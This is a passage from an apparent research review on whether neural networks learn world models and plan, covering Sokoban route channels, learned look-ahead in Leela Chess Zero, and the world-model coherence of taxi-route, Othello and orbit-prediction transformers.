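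Both sides accept that most of these networks track position accurately, so they disagree only about the form of the state representation. A researcher who looked only for grids would have missed the representation in most of them. But the networks' designers trained them to output position, so finding it inside them is no surprise, and the representation isn't emergent in Li and colleagues' sense.

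### Position that nobody supplied or asked for

*Path Integration and Object-Location Binding Emerge in an Action-Conditioned Predictive Sequence Network* (Ventura, Bosch and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem. Each scene consists of four to six letters scattered over a plane. At each step, a recurrent network receives the current letter and the displacement to another letter, like an eye movement, and predicts that other letter. It neither receives nor outputs absolute positions. With its weights fixed, the network improved during each new scene and reached its best accuracy within 35 steps.

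Ventura and colleagues withheld some jumps between letters for the first 100 steps, then tested the network on them. It predicted the right letter 99.2% of the time, which a list of observed jumps could not explain. Such a list would store each jump as a separate fact, such as "from A, two units right, to B", and six letters give 30 such facts. Storing which letter is at each position takes only six facts, and it also allows predictions about jumps the network has never seen. If B is two units to the right of A, and C is one unit above B, then a jump from A of two right and one up must lead to C.

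Classifiers could read the current position and the next one from the network's activity, perfectly so in the first layer. They could not decode the position two steps ahead above chance, which depends on a jump the network had not yet received. To test whether the network linked letters to positions, Ventura and colleagues measured how often a classifier got both right and compared this with the rate expected from separate classifiers whose errors were independent. For example, if separate classifiers got letters right 80% of the time and positions 90%, both should be right 72% of the time. In some layers, a letter and its own position were decoded together more often than independent errors would predict. Mismatched pairs, such as the current letter and the next position, showed little or no such advantage.

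Ventura and colleagues also replaced a letter in the scene after 35 steps. The network often kept predicting the old letter at that position, and this error became rare only after many more steps. Predictions for the other positions were unaffected. They call these experiments interventions, but they changed the scene rather than the network's activity, so the results don't establish that the decoded positions cause the predictions. Still, the persistent errors are what one would expect from a network that relies on a stored version of the scene.

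### From a map to a transition model

Ventura and colleagues trained their network to predict what it will observe after a given movement, so it works as a simple transition model. The state representation behind these predictions emerged without being an explicit training target. The network is not an agent, because it doesn't choose the movements, and they change only where its observations come from.

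The blind agents choose their actions, but there is little evidence that they predict the results. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to read an agent's future positions from its memory. The decoders beat chance at ten steps ahead, but that may only reflect the direction the agent was already heading. Further ahead, they did no better than decoders given the memory from a different run, and they made especially large errors when the agent later turned back. The collision probe isn't evidence of prediction either, because it reads the result of the action the agent has just taken.

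A floor plan in memory contains the information needed to predict that moving forward will hit a wall. To make that prediction, some part of the network must still combine the plan with a possible action, and none of these experiments tested for this step.

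## Do agents use their internal models to choose actions?

Studies of Sokoban, a puzzle game in which one wrong push can make a level unsolvable, offer better evidence of prediction than the studies of blind navigation agents. Researchers have decoded routes from the memory of a model-free Sokoban agent, changed its behaviour by editing those routes, and examined its weights to see how it builds them. Others have looked for a similar process in a chess network.

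### A model-free agent that benefits from extra time

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. Walking into a box pushes it to the next square, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there. The agent earns one point for each box it puts on a target and ten for completing the level, and it loses a small amount for every step.

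In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained an agent on this game using reward alone. Its recurrent network has a memory laid out like the board. In the version that later researchers studied, each of three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates each square's numbers using the same rule, which takes in the square and its eight neighbours. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a *tick*.

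After a billion steps of training, the model-free agent solved 99% of new levels. An agent with a built-in component for imagining futures solved 84%, and one whose network mirrors a standard planning algorithm solved 56%. When Guez and colleagues raised the number of boxes from four to seven, the model-free agent's performance fell by only 3.5%.

Guez and colleagues judge whether an agent plans by its behaviour. They expect a planning agent to cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better with more time to compute. To test the last point, they made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change, so the agents gained time to compute but no new information. They then solved about 5% more levels of medium difficulty. A recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve. *Planning in a recurrent neural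 network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training. After that it grows on hard levels and shrinks on medium ones, perhaps because the agent learns to solve those without the extra time.

These results suggest planning, but other explanations are possible. A recurrent network starts each level with an empty memory, and its activity may take a few ticks to settle, whatever the network computes.

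### Reading a route from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked inside an agent of this design. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They guessed that the network would store its plan square by square, and trained linear probes to answer two questions about each square:

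- In which direction will the agent be moving when it next steps onto this square?
- In which direction will the agent next push a box off this square?

The possible answers are up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the probes detect a forecast of its actions rather than the current state of the board.

Because the answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues used the F1 score instead of accuracy. For the answer "left", precision P is the share of the probe's "left" answers that are correct, and recall R is the share of true "left" squares that it finds:

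F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaging their scores over the five answers gives the following results for the best layer, next to those of probes trained on the raw board:

| Question | Squares the probe sees | Network's activity | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's direction | 1 | 0.86 | 0.23 |
| Agent's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box's direction | 1 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Box's direction | 3 × 3 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

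The network's activity at a single square is almost as informative as that of the whole neighbourhood, so the network seems to store each part of the route at the square it concerns. The comparison with the raw board is a weaker test than it looks, because a one-square probe of the raw board has access only to that square's contents, such as a wall or a box, while the network's activity there already reflects the surrounding board. An untrained network would have been a fairer comparison. The probes did improve during training, in the same period that the agent began to benefit from extra time, which partly makes up for this weakness.

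Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network instead stores a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". Probes that predicted the agent's action one to ten steps ahead did only slightly better than probes on the raw board, even though they could read a whole layer. This suggests that the network stores a route on a map rather than a sequence of moves.

The route improves while the agent stands still. Five forced pauses give the network 15 extra ticks, and the probes' scores rose over those ticks. To test what the extra ticks did, Bush and colleagues built levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns a point at once but blocks the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no pauses when the corridor was two squares long, two when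 it was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. A route that grows backwards from the far end, a few squares per tick, would explain why the delay grows with the corridor, whereas activity that merely had to settle would not.

### Editing the route

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In half of them the choice was about the agent's own path, and in the other half about the path of a box. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. To change this, they added the direction that a probe had learned for an answer to the network's activity at a chosen square, much as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT. They added "never" to the squares of the short route, and the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then completed the level by the long route. For comparison, they used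 random directions of similar size:

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random direction | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random direction | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The success rates of the random edits had standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so some random directions must have worked often and others hardly ever. Disturbing the activity along the short route is apparently sometimes enough to cause a detour. This weakens the result for boxes in layer 1, but the gap in layer 3 is too large for this to explain. The edits marked only the first square of the long route, but the agent still followed the rest of it, and the probes showed that the network had filled in the remaining squares.

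Another set of edits gives stronger evidence of planning than edits that simply tell the agent where to go. Bush and colleagues used 200 further levels with a blocked-corridor trap, none of which the agent could solve without a pause. They added a single mark to the target at the corridor's mouth, indicating that the agent would walk across this square into the corridor. The edit worked very well in layer 2. The agent now pushed the box aside instead of onto the target, even though the mark contained no information about the box. The network must have combined the edited route with the fact that a box on that square would block it.

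### How the network builds a route

A probe can show that a network contains a route, but not how the network computes it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the process from the weights of another agent of the same design. Its three layers have a total of 96 *channels*, each a map of the board with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 and identified 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from that square. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others the more distant future, so the agent can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

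The network changes these maps with *kernels*, small tables of weights that determine how the value at one square affects the values around it. For a single row of squares and pushes to the right, a simplified version of the update is

new R(x) = squash[ R(x) + a·R(x − 1) + b·R(x + 1) + e(x) ]

R(x) is the "box right" value at square x, and the squashing function keeps values within bounds. The weights a and b are positive, and e(x) is a contribution from what is on the board.

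Suppose a box is on square 2 and a target is on square 7. The agent has to push the box from each of squares 2 to 6. The board's contribution starts the route at both ends by raising R(2), where the box is, and R(6), from which a push would reach the target. In the next update, the weight a carries activity forward from 2 to 3, and b carries it backward from 6 to 5. One update later, both reach square 4 and the route is complete. A negative contribution at the target stops the route from extending past it.

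Other kernels allow turns by carrying activity from "box right" at one square to "box down" at the next. Their weights are smaller, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it.

If there is a wall on square 5, the board's contribution there is strongly negative, and so is R(5). The weight b, which had extended the route backward from the target, now passes the negative value to square 4, then to 3. The route through the wall disappears square by square, and an alternative that it had suppressed can grow. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on a level where the route first runs into a dead end. When they forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network kept the dead end and produced a route straight through the wall. They repeated the edit at places in 512 levels where a negative value seemed to be erasing a route. The edit preserved the neighbouring part of the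 route in 85% of cases in the long-term channels, but in only 49% in the short-term channels, where negative values also have other functions.

If two routes remain open, the channels for different directions inhibit each other at the square where the routes split, so a slight advantage for one route grows until the other disappears. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this inhibition, both routes stayed active. In the intact network, other channels then select the part of the remaining route at the agent's square and convert it into the next move.

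To measure how much the agent relies on stored routes, they erased what selected channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network compute them afresh:

| Channels without memory | Fall in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that erasing more channels simply does more damage. The agent still solved some levels without stored routes, presumably because nine layers of computation per move are enough to rebuild a short route from the board.

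Taufeeque and colleagues also used their understanding of the mechanism to repair a failure. The agent, trained on 10 × 10 boards, could solve a 20 × 20 version of the dead-end level but failed at 40 × 40, because activity faded after 10 to 15 squares and the two ends of the route never met. When they strengthened the weights that update the memory, the agent solved the larger level. Their main text gives the factor as 1.4, but their detailed account gives 1.2 and shows the route stuck in a loop at 1.4. They did not train the network further, but they had to add a small readout to choose the moves because the network's own final layer only fits 10 × 10 boards. The repair tests their explanation more strictly than fitting existing behaviour would, because the explanation had to predict which weights to change and in which direction.

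### Part of a transition model

For a box at position p, the transition rule in Sokoban is

next position = p + d(a), unless something blocks that square

where d(a) is one square in the direction of the push. The kernels contain both halves of this rule. The forward kernel for "right" links each square to the one on its right, which is where the box would be after the push. The turning kernels place the "down" value at that next square and not at the original one, because a box pushed right and then down starts its downward move from there. The negative values at walls supply the exception. Unlike a list of routes, these weights apply to any board.

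The agent applies this rule to pushes it has not yet made, on squares the box has not yet reached. The evidence on the blind agents' maps does not show that those agents use their maps this way. This also goes further than the board representation in Othello-GPT, which encodes only the position after the moves so far.

Taufeeque and colleagues rightly call this only part of a transition model, since no kernel produces the complete next board. The network extends the path of one box among obstacles, and other mechanisms, which they have not fully traced, handle interference between boxes. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the network first routes two boxes to the same target and then reassigns one, so it accounts for some of this interference. A model made of such pieces may be all the task requires, as the work on value equivalence suggests.

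The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover Sokoban, because it assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other. The Sokoban agent still developed parts of a transition model. This result comes from one kind of network, and it doesn't rule out an agent that plays as well without those parts.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network receives the current board and assigns a probability to each legal move in one pass through 15 layers. It still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Since the current position is given as input, the question is whether the network also represents future moves.

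Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles with a single winning move. They kept the 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

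If Leela looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, Jenner and colleagues made a small change to the board that altered Leela's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied Leela's activity at one square from the altered board into its run on the original. Copying the layer 10 activity at the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying the activity at the most influential of the unrelated squares lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%.

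They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move in 92% of cases, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

Learned patterns could explain some of this without look-ahead. If a rook can give mate on h4, that square is already important in the current position. A network might have learned that a knight sacrifice on g6 tends to work when h4 is open to a rook, and this rule would also depend on activity at h4. Using the weaker network to choose the changes rules out patterns that the weaker network has learned, but not subtler ones that only the stronger network has learned.

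Another of their experiments is harder to explain this way. Leela has components that link squares a knight, bishop or rook move apart. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook components from carrying information from the move's destination square, but left the link to the rook's starting square intact. The network could still represent the rook's arrival, but not what the rook would attack from there. In 60% of the puzzles with longer solutions, this lowered the log odds of the correct first move by at least 1.5. Blocking the components for other pieces had little effect. The network was therefore using the consequences of a piece standing on a square it did not yet occupy.

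Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play and did not test whether Leela compares several lines, which they would call search. Their choice of puzzles also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles, the first two moves end on the same square, and the results were weaker in the rest. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one sequence of moves. How it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

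Something else in the network may also override look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails on them or works normally and is overridden. It concludes that learned priors, the network's general preferences among moves, override the look-ahead. If so, the network may have looked ahead even when its move is wrong, and a right move isn't proof that look-ahead produced it.

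### Planning or habit?

An agent can store a route without having planned it. The Sokoban agent might follow routes that training had fixed, like the vacuum cleaner that looked up its actions in a table, or it might use a predictive model without simulating a future, like Ha and Schmidhuber's car-racing controller. Probing and editing the route are not enough to rule out either possibility. A habit here means a response that training has attached to a kind of situation and that the agent produces without working out what will follow.

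The two views make different predictions:

| Test | If the route is a habit | If the agent plans | Result in Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall appears across the route | The route stays the same | The route changes before the agent gets there | It changed in all five published examples |
| A wall disappears and opens a shortcut | The route stays the same | The agent switches to the shortcut | It switched in three of five examples |
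| The harm done by a tempting move lies further away | The agent needs no more time than before | The agent needs more time | It needed more time |
| An edit hides the fact that a route is blocked | The route still avoids the visible wall | The route goes through the wall | It went through the wall |

The experiment in the last row is the closest to a direct test of planning, because the edit changes how the network rates a possible route without changing the board. However, a negative value at a wall combines a prediction ("the box can't go there") with an evaluation ("this route is bad"), so the edit changes both.

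A simple habit explains most of these results poorly. The levels are new, so the agent can't have stored their solutions, and a fixed response would be unlikely to take longer when a corridor is longer. The shortcut results, however, are evidence for habit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop looking for better ones. This is compatible with planning, since a person may also stop looking after finding a good enough route, but one would expect it of a habit too.

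A more defensible sceptical view, which fits every row of the table, is that the agent has learned a habit of drawing lines. It extends them from boxes and targets, bends them at walls, and erases those that get stuck. These are all fixed local responses, much as water finds its way through a maze without considering any route.

The word "planning" still fits, because any search program also consists of fixed rules that a machine applies without reflection. Planning differs from other rule-following in what its intermediate steps represent. Unlike water that has physically flowed into a dead end, a value in the "box right" channel represents a push that the agent has not made and may never make, and the network can discard that value because of where the push would lead. A sceptic would need to show that the network does not treat these values as possible actions. The experiment at the mouth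 of the corridor suggests that it does, since a mark for a future step changed what the agent did with a box.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network two routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares missing. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route, it chose the shorter one. Although every step reduces its reward, the agent normally prefers short routes because they connect first, not because it compares their lengths. Slight changes to an obstacle or to the agent's position can also change which route it picks, for no apparent reason. A planner that compared complete routes would not choose the longer one or switch routes after such changes.

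So the agent forms possible courses of action, predicts where they lead, and discards those that fail, but it hardly ranks the ones that succeed. This is a modest form of planning as defined here. Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the agent a *mesa-optimizer*, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They base this on how routes compete and how the values resemble a learned measure of which actions are good. The label is reasonable if "goal" means only connecting boxes to targets, but misleading if it suggests that the agent could weigh up other ends.

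Researchers could distinguish between the two views more clearly by editing the forward kernels so that a push to the right carries activity two squares instead of one. If the agent plans with these kernels, it should choose routes as if boxes pushed to the right slid two squares, and make the corresponding mistakes on an ordinary board.

Conclusions about Leela have to be more cautious. Guez and colleagues ask whether a network that had learned to copy a planner almost perfectly would itself be planning. Leela is close to such a case, since its training data came from tree searches by an earlier version. It may have compressed the results of those searches into patterns, or learned to carry out some of the search itself. The experiment with the rook components is evidence that it searches in many difficult puzzles, but provides little evidence about ordinary positions, where patterns may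 be enough.

### How far the results carry over

The Sokoban network was unusually well suited to learning this kind of planning. Its memory has a place for every square, its update rule moves information between neighbouring squares, and a box moves one square at a time. Repeated ticks provide the steps of a search. The network still had to learn what to store and how to extend it. The recurrent network without a board-shaped memory solved only 74% of the levels and did not improve with extra time.

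Sokoban also makes planning easier. Boxes and targets are obvious places to start a route from either end, the whole board is visible, and the result of every push is predictable. In the Doom game, an agent would have to consider several possible fireballs and how likely each one is. The Sokoban kernels don't represent such probabilities.

The results may not depend on every detail of the design. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four more networks trained from different starting weights. Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence of similar routes in an agent whose network has 24 blocks and no recurrence. The routes become more complete from block to block, and edits in the first block could redirect the agent. They also report early results from a simplified version of Pac-Man. But both games take place on a grid, and the 24-block network also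 keeps a separate set of numbers for each square.

Leela is a different kind of network, in which any square can exchange information with any other. But it too has a place for each square, and its input includes which squares a piece could reach from there in one move. Its designers thus supplied some of the geometry that look-ahead needs. In a language model, no position in the text corresponds to a fixed place in the world, and evidence of planning has to come from other experiments.

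The methods also depend on the grid. Bush and colleagues knew which properties of each square to probe for, and Taufeeque and colleagues could see a route in a channel. In an agent that controls a robot arm or writes software, a plan might exist in a form that nobody thinks to probe for. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

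## Why do some accurate networks fail tests for a coherent model?

Probes and edits require access to a network's activity and a guess about what that activity encodes. Another kind of test needs only the network's output. If two histories lead to the same state, a network with a correct world model should make the same predictions after either one. If they lead to different states, its predictions should eventually differ. Some networks that almost never predict an illegal move fail this test. Nearly all the networks discussed here are small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and researchers trained each from scratch on one kind of sequence, such as taxi routes or planetary orbits.

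### When do two histories lead to the same state?

In a new version of the five-position corridor, the robot starts at position 1 and moving into a wall is illegal. The corridor is a *deterministic finite automaton*, meaning that it has a finite number of states, and the current state and the move determine the next state. Street maps and board games such as Othello are automata too.

The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, so the same continuations are legal after both. R and RR end at positions 2 and 3. The next move can be L or R from either position, so only longer continuations can distinguish these two histories. LL is legal after RR but not after R, and RRR is legal after R but not after RR.

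The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, makes this general. Two histories s₁ and s₂ count as equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is legal exactly when s₂x is legal.

In the smallest automaton that fits the legal sequences, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. Someone with a complete list of legal sequences could therefore, in principle, work out the five positions without seeing the corridor.

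Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, use the theorem to show why accuracy on the next move is weak evidence of a coherent model. A network that is right about every possible next move has learned the rules completely, since a legal sequence is a chain of legal moves, but one that is right almost every time may have learned nothing. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A network that always gives every column a probability of one seventh contains no information about the board. Its moves are still all legal until a column fills up, and fewer than 1% of possible boards have a full column.

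### Measuring merging and separation

Vafa and colleagues derive two measures from the theorem. *Compression* tests whether a network treats two histories that lead to the same state as equivalent. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first history and check whether it gives every move in them a probability above 1% after the second. If any move doesn't meet that threshold, the pair fails.

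A heuristic can fail this test in the corridor. Suppose a network allows at most four Rs in total, which is correct as long as the robot never turns back. The histories R and RRL both end at position 2, but the network allows RRR only after R, because RRR after RRL would make five Rs.

*Distinction* tests whether a network separates histories that lead to different states. The *boundary* between two states consists of the shortest continuations that are legal from the first but not from the second. For positions 3 and 2, it includes LL and RLLL. A network has a boundary of its own, made up of the shortest continuations it accepts after one history but not after the other. Comparing the two boundaries gives two scores:

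- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second.
- Precision is the share of the network's boundary that really is legal after the first history and illegal after the second.

A network that treats positions 2, 3 and 4 as one state has zero recall for any two of them. It could still score well on compression, so both measures are necessary.

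### Directions for a taxi

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to networks that had learned to give directions in Manhattan. They built the training data from the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and a map of 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each training sequence consists of the origin and destination, the direction of travel at each step, such as N or SW, and an end symbol. The networks never received the map. One learned from shortest paths, another from shortest paths on maps with distances altered to imitate traffic, and a third from random walks.

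The networks gave good directions. Between 96% and 99% of their routes for new pairs of places were legal, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The new measures were less favourable:

| Training routes | Next move legal | Position read by a probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
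| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly, but half the time it failed to recognize when two histories led to the same state. When the researchers looked only one move ahead, its score on this second measure, called compression, was 100%.

The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 of this network's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a false one only when a route contained an illegal move. The map included streets that ran in a different direction from their label and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. For comparison, they drew a map from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate. This map was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors had some pattern.

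Without a coherent model, the networks became less reliable when forced to take detours. The researchers sometimes replaced a network's choice with the legal move it rated lowest. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 93% of the time when half its moves were detours, but only 51% when three quarters were.

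Training on random data also gave the more coherent model in Othello. The version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction precision and distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, 0.65 on distinction precision and 0.27 on distinction recall. When random legal moves replaced a tenth of each model's choices, the championship version completed 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the random version.

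Random play reaches and leaves the same state in many ways, so a network trained on it benefits more from treating the histories that lead to that state as equivalent. Efficient drivers and tournament players follow a much narrower set of paths. The amount of data could also explain the Othello result, since there were over a hundred times as many random games as tournament games. It is a less likely explanation for the taxi result. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reports that the network trained on routes with traffic processed about 8.4 billion symbols over five passes through its data, while the random-walk network processed about 4.7 billion.

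### A good map inside the network with the impossible map

Beckmann and colleagues examined the internal activity of the random-walk taxi network. They averaged the activity over many visits to each intersection to get a direction that represents that intersection. In layer 18, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

They then edited the encoded position. Suppose a taxi is just south of its destination, so the network would send it north. They subtract the direction for the taxi's intersection and add the one for an intersection just west of the destination. If the network uses the encoded position, it should now choose east. For 94% of the intersections they tested, edits like this worked more than half the time. In 200 trials, the success rate was 93%, compared with 8% when they used random intersections.

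Linear probes also correctly predicted where a given move would lead for 89% of legal moves at intersections left out of the probes' training. The network thus has and uses an accurate state representation, and it encodes much of the information a transition model needs.

The taxi network's illegal moves come mostly from errors in its representation of the taxi's position. It represents each of more than 4,500 intersections as a direction in its activity, and these directions overlap because most of their variation lies in only 244 dimensions. The average angle between a direction and its nearest neighbour is 48 degrees, so a signal of strength w for the true intersection also produces a signal of about 0.67w for the neighbour. At w = 500 the true intersection leads by about 165, but at w = 170 it leads by only 56, which is close to the typical noise of around 50 in the position code. Noise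 can then make a wrong intersection the most active one, and the network may choose a move that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

The signal is weakest when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. Such situations make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides in the map test, because its origins and destinations are much further apart. They account for 57% of the rides that leave the map. The reconstruction procedure could not distinguish a wrong map from a correct map on which the taxi had lost its place, because it added a false street in either case.

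The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of histories and found that the network had encoded the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they kept the histories the same and moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, so the failures mainly reflected errors on the long routes that followed. The test is also very strict. If each of 30 continuations had an independent 2% chance of failing, 45% of pairs would fail.

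As a check, the researchers kept reinforcing the signal for the taxi's true position during the tests. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Poor localization thus explains much of the failure, but perhaps not all. Vafa and colleagues could also reply that they define a recovered world model by the sequences a network accepts, and that this network still accepts illegal ones, even if the cause is poor localization rather than a faulty map.

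In the shortest-path network, by contrast, the same methods could read only 12.7% of intersections with 90% accuracy, and edits worked reliably for only 14.9%. A trained probe could read the taxi's position 92% of the time, but edits based on that probe produced the right move in only about a fifth of trials. The network does use an encoded compass bearing to the destination. Its routes were the most efficient of the three, yet it seems to have produced them without a usable map of Manhattan.

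### Longer training and other objectives

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, repeated the random-walk experiment with six passes through the data because performance had not levelled off after one. An ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression, up from 0.50 in the original experiment. When random detours replaced three quarters of its moves, it produced valid routes 85% of the time, up from 74%. Too little training may explain part of the original failure.

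They also argue that ordinary training gives a transformer no reason to merge histories, because it can look up any earlier move when it needs to. Their method adds a second network, which has to predict the transformer's next hidden state h from the current one and the next move x:

hₜ₊₁ ≈ p(hₜ, xₜ₊₁)

If this prediction and the prediction of the next move are both perfect, hₜ must contain everything in the history that matters for the future. One can get the odds of the next move from hₜ, then the next hidden state from hₜ and that move, and repeat these steps to the end of the sequence. The method in effect trains the network towards having a transition model. It raised compression to 0.71 and success under detours to 95%. The advantage may be smaller, because when Beckmann and colleagues ran the original test code on the released networks, compression was 0.52 without the extra objective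 and 0.56 with it.

A network can also merge too many histories. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training networks to predict several future taxi moves at once helped them align histories that share a future, but slightly lowered their distinction precision.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

People use world models to draw conclusions from little information in new situations. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) based a test on this, called the *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a network generalizes when researchers fine-tune it (train it a little further on a new task), whereas the probes discussed so far read a network's activity.

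Their simplest case is a corridor like the one above. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the network on 100 histories labelled according to the position where they end. They do this for 100 different sets of labels and compare the network's predictions for new histories:

- *Respecting state*: how often do two histories that end in the same state get the same label?
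- *Distinguishing state*: how often do two histories that end in different states get different labels?

A transformer trained on the five-position corridor always made a legal move its top prediction, but it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and 0.92. This fits the argument of Teoh and colleagues, because a recurrent network has to carry information about the past in a memory of fixed size.

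### Orbits without gravity

In the best-known use of the inductive bias probe, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens (the symbols in its sequences) from simulated planetary orbits. Given a planet's past positions, the transformer predicted the next one with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions account for all the variation. It was also far more accurate than repeating the last position.

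Newton's law gives the force between a planet and its sun as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The masses, relative positions and relative velocities make up the state. If the network had organized its knowledge around that state, it should have been able to learn the force from a few examples. The researchers fine-tuned it on the true force at 1% of the points on orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

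They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). When the search was run on the predictions of a simple predictor that received the true state, it found the correct law every time.

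The comparison favours that predictor somewhat. When the sun is much heavier than a planet and stays still, the planet's mass cancels out of its motion, so no network can infer that mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data. The problem also does not affect the force arrows in our solar system, because they rescaled the arrows' lengths within each orbit. In another experiment, they used two bodies of similar mass, whose motion does contain information about both masses, and the search again failed to find Newton's law.

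### Which choices produced Newtonian forces?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and represented each bin by a vector that started out random, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. In the released network, a linear readout of the bin vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, so points on a circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate positions, it is hard to compute a distance or its inverse square.

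In smaller experiments on a one-dimensional wave, the error of this readout followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins thus requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Fewer bins help, and so does feeding in the coordinates as plain numbers.

Vafa and colleagues found that plain numbers worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors that build up when a network predicts a long path from its own earlier predictions. They added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers worked better than bins for every amount of data they tried.

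The network still did not encode force precisely until they also limited how much of the past it could use. Over a short time step Δ, Newton's law gives the next position r as roughly

r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) − Δ² GM r(t) / |r(t)|³

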